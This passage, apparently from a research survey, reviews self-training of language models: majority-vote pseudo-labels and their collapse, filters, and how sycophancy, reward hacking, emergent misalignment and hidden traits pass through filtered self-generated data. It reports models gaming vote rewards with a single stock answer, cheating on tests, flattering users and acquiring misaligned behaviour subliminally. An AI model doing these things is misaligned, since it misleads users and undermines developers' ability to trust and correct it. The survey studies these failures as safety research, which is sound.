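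A filter can do both. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how good it has to be. They analyzed a simple classifier that chooses between two labels and has unlimited artificial data. If p is the share of correct candidates, and the filter accepts correct ones at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, training succeeds when

pa > (1 − p)b,

which means that more than half of the kept data must be correct. A filter with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 meets this condition as long as more than 10% of the candidates are correct. In experiments on matrix calculations and news summaries, unfiltered artificial data made models worse, and imperfect filters were enough to prevent it. The exact threshold is unlikely to hold for language models, which choose among far more than two answers.

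Post-training rarely resembles the model collapse setup in *Nature*. STaR, ReST-EM and DeepSeek-R1 used answer keys to filter outputs and restarted from a model pretrained largely on human text. For Llama 2, Meta filtered with reward models trained on human comparisons and later kept the best answers from all earlier rounds, which is a form of accumulation.

Two weaknesses remain. On hard prompts, an ordinary filter can fall below the threshold: at p = 0.05, the filter in the example keeps data that are only 32% accurate. And checking for correctness doesn't protect variety. Song and colleagues found that models trained on answers they had approved themselves lost rare correct answers within a few rounds. (Nor does it stop a model from passing on undesirable traits through correct answers.)

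### Letting the model vote

A majority vote can label problems without an answer key. The model writes several candidate solutions for each problem, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Most recent experiments with this method use reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for candidates whose answer matches the label and 0 for the rest.

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied majority voting to benchmark problems without showing the model the answers. For each problem, they took a majority vote over 64 candidate responses and used 32 of them for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. Its score on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

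The size of these gains partly reflects the choice of model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which *random* rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. In another, the model reconstructed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, which suggests that it had seen many of them before. Still, majority voting also raised the MATH-500 score of Llama 3.1 8B, whose model family gained little from random rewards, from 48.6% to 63.7%.

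### How wrong labels give mostly right rewards

AIME problems are so hard that only 37% of the majority-vote labels were correct at the start of training. Yet Zuo and colleagues found that 92% of the rewards matched those an answer key would have given.

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 204. Of 32 candidates, five give 210, none gives 204, and the other 27 give scattered wrong answers. The majority vote makes 210 the label, so five candidates are wrongly rewarded. The other 27 get zero, as they would have with the correct label, so 84% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers were about this scattered at first, with the most common one making up 16.6% of the total. The reported averages imply that about 87% of the rewards were right even on problems with a wrong label.

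That figure overstates the quality of the signal. Under GRPO, the algorithm used here, the five candidates that say 210 each get a weight of +2.32 and the other 27 each get −0.43. The positive and negative weights are equal in total size, so half of the total weight reinforces a wrong answer, although only 16% of the rewards are wrong.

Drawing more votes makes the majority more likely to match the model's most common answer, which helps only if that answer is correct. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates errors caused by too small a sample from errors that occur because the model's most common answer is wrong. For example, if a problem has only two plausible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time, a vote of 9 candidates finds it 73% of the time and a vote of 65 finds it about 95% of the time. If the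 model gives the correct answer 40% of the time, the same votes find it 27% and about 5% of the time.

### What carries over to filtered fine-tuning

Most of the 92% are wrong answers that correctly got a zero. Fine-tuning on filtered answers discards these and keeps only the answers that agree with the vote. If a problem's label is wrong, all the answers kept for it are wrong. If developers kept one answer per problem, a label accuracy of 37% would make 37% of the training data correct.

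Majority votes can still work for fine-tuning if the model is usually right. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM write 32 solutions to each training question, then fine-tuned it on the solutions whose answers matched the majority. Its single-attempt accuracy on GSM8K's grade-school math problems rose from 56.5% to 73.5%, just short of the 74.4% that a majority vote had achieved before training. Zuo and colleagues regard the accuracy of this starting vote as the limit for fine-tuning on a fixed set of votes. Their own method exceeded the starting vote's accuracy, in one case by more than 20 points, because it took a new vote after every update and the labels improved during training.

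In *On-Policy Self-Training*, Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026) measured how much wrong answers in fine-tuning data harm a model. They trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on questions and answers it had written, with some of the answers replaced by wrong ones. Before training, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Answers replaced with wrong ones | MMLU after fine-tuning |
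|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8% |
| 25% | 38.1% |
| 50% | 35.4% |
| 75% | 33.1% |

The small benefit had turned into a loss by the time half the answers were replaced. Some of the remaining answers were presumably wrong too, so the real tolerance for errors is lower than the table suggests.

Developers could keep only problems on which most of the model's answers agree. This raises accuracy on average, but it lets through errors that the model makes consistently.

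### When agreement replaces correctness

A model can earn a perfect reward from majority votes by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of math problems and tested it on separate competitions. With each collection, the model's score peaked at about twice its starting level, and with two of them it matched the peak of a model trained with the correct answers.

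The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 mostly hard competition problems. Trained on these with its own votes, the model reached about 75% of the final performance it achieved when trained with correct answers. After 400 to 600 training steps, its accuracy began to fall while the reward from its votes jumped. By the end, it answered almost every question with nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. The model also broke down on the easier MATH problems when trained for more than two passes through them.

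Researchers call this collapse as well, but it is a case of reward hacking. Training increased agreement as intended, but agreement stopped being a sign of correctness. The model collapse reported in *Nature* happened instead because models copied imperfect samples and lost information. Shafayat and colleagues consider it an open question how far the findings on model collapse apply to reinforcement learning, which doesn't fine-tune a model directly on its own text.

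He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for settings that would prevent the breakdown. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO, varying the randomness of the answers, the size of the updates, the number of candidates and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination broke down after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. In one run, by Gupta and Joshi's reading, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass, while the model's reward kept rising.

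The model broke down sooner with more candidates per problem. It broke down within 180 steps with 32 candidates and within 220 with 16, but completed a full pass through the data with eight or fewer. A vote over more candidates more reliably picks the answer the model already gives most often, so training reinforces that answer faster.

He and colleagues trace the breakdown to sharpening, which also limits models that score their own answers. Each round of training raises the odds of the majority answer, whether or not it is correct. They prove that if the same answer keeps winning the vote, the model ends up giving it every time.

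Other groups have seen the same decline. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that accuracy dropped sharply when three Qwen models (1.7 to 8 billion parameters) trained on MATH with majority votes. Accuracy stayed stable in the same tests with the paper's own method, which also has the model vote on a reworded version of each question.

Average scores can hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Lin and colleagues (2026) in which three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%. Their average accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose because they became more reliable on problems they could already solve.

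### Why the wrong votes cancel at first

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training helps even if half the push on a mislabeled problem favors a wrong answer. Training updates the same parameters for all the problems in a batch, so each problem's label has little influence on how the model answers that problem. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, the label accounted for less than 1% of the change in how the model answered, and the other problems accounted for the rest.

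The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors push the model in the same direction across problems. If 256 problems each contribute one unit, they add up to 256 units when they share a direction, but only about 16, the square root of 256, when their directions are unrelated and partly cancel. Correct rewards share a direction, probably because habits such as careful calculation help with many problems. The errors from wrong votes were almost as unrelated as random noise. In five Qwen and Llama models, the expected update from majority votes pointed in nearly the same direction as the one from correct answers.

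Wilson and colleagues then corrupted correct rewards in two ways. They either flipped some at random or flipped the same number by a rule that penalized long correct answers and rewarded short wrong ones. The table shows how well the resulting update agrees with the uncorrupted one. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a negative value means that training would push the model away from the right answers. (Values slightly above 1 are sampling error.)

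| Rewards flipped | At random | By answer length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random errors slow training but don't misdirect it, while errors that share a pattern can ruin it even when they are no more frequent. This also fits the eventual breakdown, because once a model starts giving one stock answer to everything, training rewards the same error on every problem and no opposing errors cancel it out.

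However, the evidence covers only the first 20 training steps of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, long before the breakdowns on DAPO. Even in those steps, training with correct answers had an advantage. On MATH-500, training with majority votes raised accuracy on a single attempt by 23.7 points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct answers. But it raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 attempts by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct answers, so it mostly taught the model to give its existing majority answer on the first try.

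He and colleagues also found that a model can improve while training on wrong majority votes. They picked 32 problems on which more than 40% of the model's answers agreed and almost all of the majorities were wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, yet the model had improved on two separate math competitions. Training on so few problems changed the model very little overall. Training on 32 or 128 randomly selected problems never caused a breakdown within 600 steps, while training on 512 or more did. The model may have learned something general, such as how to present a final answer, since it can hardly have learned mathematics from the labels.

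Errors should in principle also cancel in fine-tuning, because it too averages over many examples. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect majority votes to fail when a model revisits the same problems until errors accumulate. Filtered fine-tuning often makes several passes over one fixed set of answers.

### Stopping early and buying a few labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy declines. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on these peaked. The model was then close to its best on every other test. This takes far fewer known answers than training on an answer key, but somebody still has to supply them.

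They also tried taking all the votes from the original model so that the labels could not drift during training. This kept training stable and worked about as well as fresh votes did before their performance declined. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update. The two teams used different models and measures, so the value of fixed labels remains unsettled.

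Training on only the easiest third of DAPO delayed the breakdown for at least three passes and gave results comparable to training on all of DAPO with correct answers. The researchers could identify the easy problems without an answer key, by how strongly the model's answers to each problem agreed with one another.

People can also label the problems on which the majority answer is likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) in which the researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. Training stayed stable when they targeted such problems but broke down when they chose problems at random.

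A rough calculation shows why it matters which problems people label. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority answer was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems. If people labeled a random fifth of the problems, only about a quarter of their labels would correct an error, and 21% of all the problems would still have wrong labels. If the same number of labels all went to problems the majority got wrong, only 6% would still have wrong labels. No method can target errors that well without already knowing the answers, and a model's confidence is a poor guide to errors it makes consistently. But the experiment suggests that a small amount of human work can protect a large set of self-labeled data.

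### Proof checkers and interpreters

For some problems, software can help check the answer. *JURY-RL* (Chen et al., 2026) accepts a majority answer only if the proof checker Lean verifies a formal proof of it. Gupta and Joshi report that this method averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 for training with correct answers. A model translates the question into a formal statement. Lean checks only the proof, not whether the statement matches the question, and about 15% of the answers that pass are wrong.

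Even an unreliable checker can improve a vote if it is used to weight answers rather than exclude them. In another experiment from the same survey, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a software-assisted checker approved were correct. Giving those answers more weight in the vote still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding everything the checker rejected made results worse. This suggests that a weak checker should not be used as a strict filter for fine-tuning data.

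Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, used a code interpreter to label problems for fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote short programs in Lua and predicted four times what each would print. If any prediction was wrong, the program went into the training set with its real output as the answer. After each round, a fresh copy of the original model trained on the whole set, which grew from 300 programs to 900 and then 2,100.

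Schröder reversed the usual filter by keeping problems the model got wrong at least once, including ones it never solved, whereas rejection sampling keeps problems it solved at least once. This is possible because the interpreter provides the correct answer as well as checking the model's. The method therefore avoids the bias toward easy problems, although it still includes some. For example, a program that the model predicts correctly 90% of the time has a 34% chance of being included.

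On a new exam of 2,340 programs, the model answered 8.3% correctly before training and 8.7%, 13.8% and 16.7% after the three rounds. The results didn't meet the success criteria Schröder had registered in advance, because the first round brought no clear gain. It is also unclear whether training in several rounds helped. A model trained once on 2,100 programs, all proposed by the original model, scored 14.6%, and the 2.1-point difference from the third-round score could be chance. Most of the improvement seems to come from having more labeled programs. The same approach brought no gain on tasks in real software projects, or for an agent with 27 billion parameters.

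Some puzzles are easy enough to check that a model can verify its own answers. He and colleagues used Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and had the model check its own expressions. Its verdicts became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit the checks, but their accuracy then recovered. The share of correct solutions kept rising. Self-checking works for arithmetic because the question contains everything needed to check the answer.

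### Problems that the model writes itself

Most of these methods still start with problems that people wrote. Sick and colleagues gave their Gemma models only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra". The model wrote a question, some reasoning and an answer, and each question then went through three tests:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing its earlier work. If the new answer differs, the question is discarded.
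2. It rewords the question and answers that version. A different answer suggests that the wording was ambiguous.
3. The model in training attempts the question several times. If it always gives the expected answer, there is little left to learn, and the question is dropped.

The developers then used on-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used to merge its specialist models. But here the teacher and student are versions of the same model, and only the teacher sees the written reasoning and answer. Because the student never has to copy the answer itself, the method is much more tolerant of errors than fine-tuning. With 75% of the answers replaced by wrong ones and no screening, the model still scored 40.8% on MMLU, above its starting score of 37.5%.

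Without any screening or added errors, training raised the score to 42.7%. Checking answers for consistency brought it to 45.4%, and dropping questions that were too easy brought it to 47.7%. The average gain across MMLU and two other tests was 7.3 points, compared with 8.3 for the same kind of training on human-written questions and solutions.

Much of this improvement probably came from making better use of what the model already knew. The 47.7% is a score for answering without reasoning first. When the same model could reason first, its MMLU score rose only from 69.9% to 71.1% after training. The grade-school math score rose more, from 72.7% to 80.9%, but training on three subjects at once lowered the score on the harder MATH-500 problems from 56.5% to 51.6%.

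The screening also can't detect an error that the model makes every time. If the model has learned a common misconception about physics, it will give the same wrong answer to the original question and the reworded one, and both will pass. People still chose the topics, taking some from the subject categories of the benchmarks they later used to test the model.

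## What passes the filter: sycophancy, hidden traits and reward hacking

A filter checks an answer for one quality, usually correctness, but a model that trains on the answer learns from all of it, including its tone and reasoning. Faults that the filter doesn't check for can survive a round of self-training, or grow. Researchers have tested this by giving models a known fault or an odd preference, having them write training data, and measuring what other copies of the models learned from it.

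### Seven methods and four planted faults

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven forms of consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different samples, wordings or formats. Rejection sampling with the model's own scores is one form. The researchers, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, took seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and trained copies of them to have one of four faults:

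- Reward hacking. The models saw examples of cheating on harmless tasks, such as writing a program that handles only the cases its tests check.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehavior that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The models trained on subtly risky financial advice, such as investing emergency savings in volatile assets. They then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world.
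- Sycophancy. The models trained on about 20 math problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. They went on to confirm wrong answers too.
- Reliance on a misleading clue. The models learned to rate restaurant reviews from a set in which every review that mentioned the ambiance was positive.

After this training, the models agreed with a user's wrong answer 78% of the time on average, and cheated in 76% of the tests for reward hacking.

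In five of the seven methods, the faulty model wrote new training data and the researchers fine-tuned it on that data. Three of these methods selected answers. One kept the most probable of three answers, another used a separate small model to pick one of three, and the third kept an answer only if the model gave the same one when asked in another format. The other two methods kept everything. In one, the model revised its first draft, and in the other, a simplified version of Self-Rewarding Language Models, it put a score in front of its answer. The last two of the seven methods used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without, and trained the model to respond the same way to both.

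Reward hacking fell in 63% of the runs, emergent misalignment in 72%, and reliance on the misleading clue in half, as it would by chance. Sycophancy fell in only 25%. That figure may make sycophancy look slightly worse than it was, because runs with no change count as runs in which the fault did not fall, even if the model already agreed with every wrong answer and could not get worse. The paper reports 602 runs, but its results by fault add up to 682.

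The paired-prompt methods had the largest effects, cutting reward hacking by about 50 percentage points and raising sycophancy by 10 to 19. But models trained this way averaged only 26% to 28% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so the training may have damaged their general abilities. The effect on sycophancy also depends on how the model behaved before training. Africa and Mani point out that Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same approach in 2025. The models in that earlier work rarely flattered users when the prompt contained no misleading cue, and the training extended this behavior to prompts with one. The models in the UK experiment were sycophantic to begin with, so the training spread sycophancy instead.

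### When higher scores go with a fault

Picking answers by score can change how common a fault is in the training data. Africa and Mani prove that if the probability that an answer shows the fault rises with its score, the highest-scoring of several candidates shows the fault more often than a random candidate does, and drawing more candidates never lowers that rate. If the probability falls as the score rises, selection makes the fault less common. The highest of several scores tends to be higher than a single score, so selection shifts the data toward traits common among high-scoring answers.

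Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. A reward model gives a high score to half of all answers, and flattery appears in 60% of those but only 40% of the low-scoring ones. With three candidates, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one has a high score, so the selected answer flatters the user 57.5% of the time. With ten candidates, the figure is almost 60%. A reward model trained on human comparisons would behave like this if annotators tended to prefer answers that agreed with them.

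In the experiments, however, an answer's score was nearly unrelated to whether it was faulty. When the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score, the share of faulty answers usually differed by less than 10 percentage points between groups. For one 70-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 47% to 56%. Selection could therefore change the share of reward hacking in that model's training data by at most nine points, yet reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points in the 70-billion-parameter runs.

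The number of candidates also had no consistent effect. In tests of reward hacking with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers drew between 1 and 16 candidates per prompt. Drawing a single candidate, which leaves nothing to select, reduced reward hacking about as much as drawing any larger number. When the model scored its own answers, one candidate gave the largest reduction and eight gave none.

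Africa and Mani ran two further comparisons on four of the smaller models. In one, the model wrote a single answer to each prompt and trained on every answer, with no filter. In the other, a separately trained reward model picked the best of several answers, much as Meta's did for Llama 2 and Llama 3. The table gives the average change in each fault, in percentage points.

| Fault | Five data-writing methods | Unfiltered self-training | Outside reward model |
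|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −9.1 | −7.1 | −6.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −1.8 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| Misleading clue | −0.3 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Sycophancy | +4.2 | −0.7 | +1.5 |

Unfiltered self-training had similar effects to the other methods, except on sycophancy. Africa and Mani conclude that most of the change comes from training on a new set of self-written answers, regardless of which answers the filter keeps, and that selection and revision mainly affect sycophancy.

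The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Unfiltered training did not raise sycophancy on average, but it lowered sycophancy in only 30% of runs, within the range of 12% to 42% for the five methods. In direct comparisons, only one method raised sycophancy significantly more than unfiltered training did. The two largest increases came from revising drafts and from adding scores, neither of which involves choosing among candidates.

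Sycophancy may be harder to remove because it is uniform. The sycophantic answers followed one template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, from guessing the test cases to repeating a question to raise a word count. Africa and Mani suggest that training on a few hundred new answers disrupts a fragile habit but reinforces a stable one. At 70 billion parameters, reward hacking rose in all ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. These results are consistent with that explanation if reward hacking is more coherent in larger models. The researchers ran each of these settings only once and call the results exploratory.

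The average increase in sycophancy came almost entirely from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training. Its sycophancy rose by 19.8 points, while that of the instruction-tuned version fell by 0.2. The five smaller models averaged an increase of about 4 points, so the other four must have barely changed on average. Ordinary post-training seems to protect a model, at least against sycophancy. But developers often restart self-training from a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1, and Africa and Mani warn that developers may apply such methods before any training on human preferences.

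The outside reward model is the most relevant case for commercial practice. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of its 20 runs, although the average increase was small. A high score for general quality evidently doesn't guarantee that an answer isn't sycophantic. Developers could add a filter for sycophancy, because anyone who knows the correct answer can see that the model has agreed with a wrong one, but other traits leave no such evidence in the text.

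### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384". A filter removed any output that contained anything other than numbers in a strict format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining sequences and asked it about its favorite animal in many different ways. The copy had become much more likely to name the owl.

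The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that, with GPT-4.1, student models whose teacher had a favorite animal or tree named it more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for those whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

Misalignment spread in the same way. Students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

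Another of the experiments more closely resembles self-training on math problems. A misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions, and the researchers kept only those that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. Students trained on the remaining solutions still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. This filter was stricter than the one in STaR, which checked only the final answer.

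Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that some hint of the trait got through the filter, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Cloud and colleagues looked for such hints by reading many examples themselves and asking language models to detect the trait, but neither method worked reliably. Cloud told the magazine that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at picking out the ones associated with a trait.

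Better evidence comes from changing the student's base model. A student based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up a preference for owls from numbers written by a teacher based on the same model, but a student based on Qwen2.5 did not. If the numbers had contained a readable hint about owls, the Qwen student should have been able to pick it up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier model.

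### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical parameters. If the teacher then changes slightly and the student takes one sufficiently small training step to imitate the teacher's outputs, the student moves toward the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the outputs are about.

Training a model to prefer owls shifts its parameters in some direction, which slightly changes the probabilities of everything else it writes, including numbers. A student with the same original parameters can reproduce those changed probabilities by shifting in a similar direction, so it also picks up some of the preference for owls. In a model with different original parameters, the same change in the numbers corresponds to a different shift, which need not affect its preference for owls.

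The researchers also demonstrated the effect in a small image classifier. It learned to recognize handwritten digits by imitating a teacher model, although its training included no handwritten digits and none of the teacher's outputs for digit classes.

The theorem covers a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many. It also doesn't predict how strongly a particular trait will appear, and a student can move toward its teacher overall without showing all of the teacher's habits.

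Self-training always meets the condition of a shared starting point, because the model that writes the data and the model that learns from it are versions of the same model. Restarting from the original parameters in each round, as STaR and ReST-EM do, offers no protection, because it reproduces the design of the owl experiment, in which a changed copy of a model writes data for a fresh one. Cloud and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to reward hack and then writes reasoning for other models to train on. Those models might learn to reward hack too, even if all the reasoning looks harmless.

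### How strong and how common the effect is

The UK team planned to include subliminal learning as a fifth fault but dropped it because they could rarely produce it. In 25 attempts with five models, fewer than 20% raised the preference by more than five percentage points. This is weak evidence against the original result because the setup differed considerably. The appendix describes a training set of only 50 examples, in which the model answered "owl" outright to questions about its favorite animal.

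*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) is a more direct test. It confirmed the main finding and extended it to chess moves written by the teacher, where the effect was generally weaker. The effect also depended heavily on the model. A Qwen model picked up traits much more strongly than a Gemma model, and a Ministral model showed essentially no effect for any trait on either task.

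Models also don't always need a shared starting point for traits to pass between them. The *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, says the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Developers who use another company's model to write their training data may therefore be less safe than the first experiments suggested.

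*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed hidden traits through ten generations of models, each trained on data from the one before. Traces of the traits inside the models dropped sharply in the first generation and then faded slowly, and in the tenth they were still at 57.5% of the teacher's level. These traces don't always affect what a model says, but repeated self-training alone seems unlikely to remove the traits.

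Most of this work involves simple traits such as favorite animals. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested unsafe behavior in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. The students still acquired the behavior after a filter removed visible signs of it from the training data. For some teachers, the filter discarded between 39% and 84% of their output, compared with less than 1% for ordinary models. Such heavy filtering might have distorted the data, but the behavior also spread in larger models, where the filter kept most examples.

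### Traits can also come from the judge

A model judge can pass a trait to a student model without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small Llama and Qwen students write lists of made-up syllables or numbers. A judge scored each list, and the student trained on the scores with GRPO. The judge was usually a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had made to favor a particular animal. A second student trained the same way with a judge that favored a different animal.

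In 17 of 48 settings, the students' preferences moved toward their own judge's animal. Typically, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed by about 7% between the students, too little to change which animal they named when asked. Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these tendencies appeared in the students' answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family.

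These experiments used reinforcement learning, in which every score influences training. Rejection sampling uses only the decision to keep or discard an answer, which probably reveals less about the judge. Still, the result is another reason not to use a model as the only judge of its own answers.

### Learning to cheat from honest solutions

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* that a model can learn reward hacking from examples that contain no hacks. They used programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the program had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A program can pass such a test only by treating those inputs as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack.

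The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini solved the problems under an instruction to pass the tests, "even if you must special-case your solution". It hacked 28% of the time.
2. The researchers drew ten candidates per problem and kept only honest solutions. A model judge looked for hacks, and the researchers then inspected the results by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
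3. They deleted the instruction to pass the tests and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the bare problems with the honest solutions.

The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Training on the same solutions with the instruction left in place made the model hack less.

The solutions were honest, but the reasoning before them often focused on the tests. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In the problem with three numbers, it considered adding a condition to get around the faulty test, then wrote the correct program. Such reasoning made sense under the original instruction, but training on it without that instruction taught the model to think about passing the tests when nobody had asked it to, which sometimes led to a hack.

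OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses the same mechanism for a good purpose, with safety rules in place of the bad instruction.

The effect could also have been subliminal, since GPT-4o-mini was both teacher and student. To test this, Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often from the start, hacked less. But all the models hacked more than they did when trained with the instruction left in place. Part of the effect must therefore come from reasoning in the examples that any model can learn from. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so part of it may also be subliminal.

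The post also reports that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on hacks alone. A commenter pointed out that this comparison is less striking than it sounds, because the ordinary training kept the instruction in the prompt. The model may therefore have learned to hack mainly when told to.

The researchers confirmed the effect only in this programming task and a multiple-choice version of it. They also didn't train a model on the programs without the reasoning, which would have shown more directly whether the effect came from the reasoning. They think the effect is almost certainly not why leading models reward hack today. But it shows that a perfect filter on final answers is not enough when the training data includes the reasoning, as it did for STaR and DeepSeek-R1.

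Filtering the reasoning too might work where the problem is visible in the text. But Cloud and colleagues filtered the reasoning in their math experiment, and misalignment still got through. Changing the prompts may be more promising. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, the model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages gaming the measure, then trains on them under a more permissive prompt. This reduced gaming even though the judge that selected the answers still rewarded it.

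### What checks after training can add

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three traits that commercial Gemini models acquire from supervised fine-tuning: expressing negative emotions, being confused about dates, and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Here too, the paper reports that removing examples with undesirable properties "frequently works surprisingly poorly", and it considers seven possible explanations.

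The most direct check is to test the finished model for faults the filter did not measure. Africa and Mani recommend doing this after every round of consistency training, and again at the size developers intend to release, because reward hacking fell in their smaller models but rose in the largest. They also advise removing sycophancy before self-training starts. Testing the finished model would have caught the increases in sycophancy and reward hacking in these experiments, because both appeared in ordinary answers, but it could miss faults in a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test.

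Developers cannot identify accepted hacks from their training records alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that sometimes accepts a hack. Even a complete log of the prompts, answers, verdicts and changes to the model would look the same if the accepted hacks had been correct answers. Detecting them takes outside information, such as a better test or a person who reads the code. Azarbal and colleagues could do this because they had only 146 examples, whereas DeepSeek had about 800,000.

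When datasets are large, comparing them as a whole may be more practical than reading individual examples. In the study of unsafe agents, plans from the biased teachers averaged 9 to 14 words, while those from the original model averaged about 65. A program could tell the two sets apart perfectly using only which words appeared. The filter's rejection rate was also a warning sign. But these comparisons require data from a model known to be sound, and a difference in style doesn't show which trait caused it.

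Researchers are also looking for traits inside the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a hidden trait without access to the training data, by comparing the changes that fine-tuning made to the model's parameters with directions that correspond to particular words. The paper also describes a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the trait is passed on mainly through a few tokens, where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Leaving these tokens out of training removed most of the effect, but developers need to know which traits to compare in order to find them.

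*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another, partial defense, which combines models trained on different datasets so that a trait from a minority of the datasets doesn't appear in the answers. Each model trained on affected data still acquires the trait. The defense also works only if most of the datasets are clean, which is doubtful in self-training, where a single model may have written them all.

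The *Nature* paper recommends that safety evaluations also examine where a model and its training data came from. For self-trained models, this means developers should record which version wrote each example and what prompt it was given. If they later discover that one version was misaligned, they have reason to distrust everything it wrote, including its correct answers to math problems.

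## Replacing human labels with model labels: controlled comparisons

Developers use model judges mainly because human labeling is slow and expensive. To test whether model labels lower quality, researchers can keep the prompts, answers and training method the same and change only the source of the labels.

### The same pairs, labeled by people and by a model

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, ran this test at Google on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and giving harmless ones. They started with public collections of answer pairs in which people had already chosen the better answer, with about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs for each kind of conversation. They then had PaLM 2 L, a large language model, label the pairs again, showing it the answers in both orders.

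The team trained one reward model on each set of labels, then used each reward model to train a much smaller PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. Three human raters judged each of about 2,000 sets of answers.

| Human raters' verdict | Human labels | Model labels |
|---|---|---|
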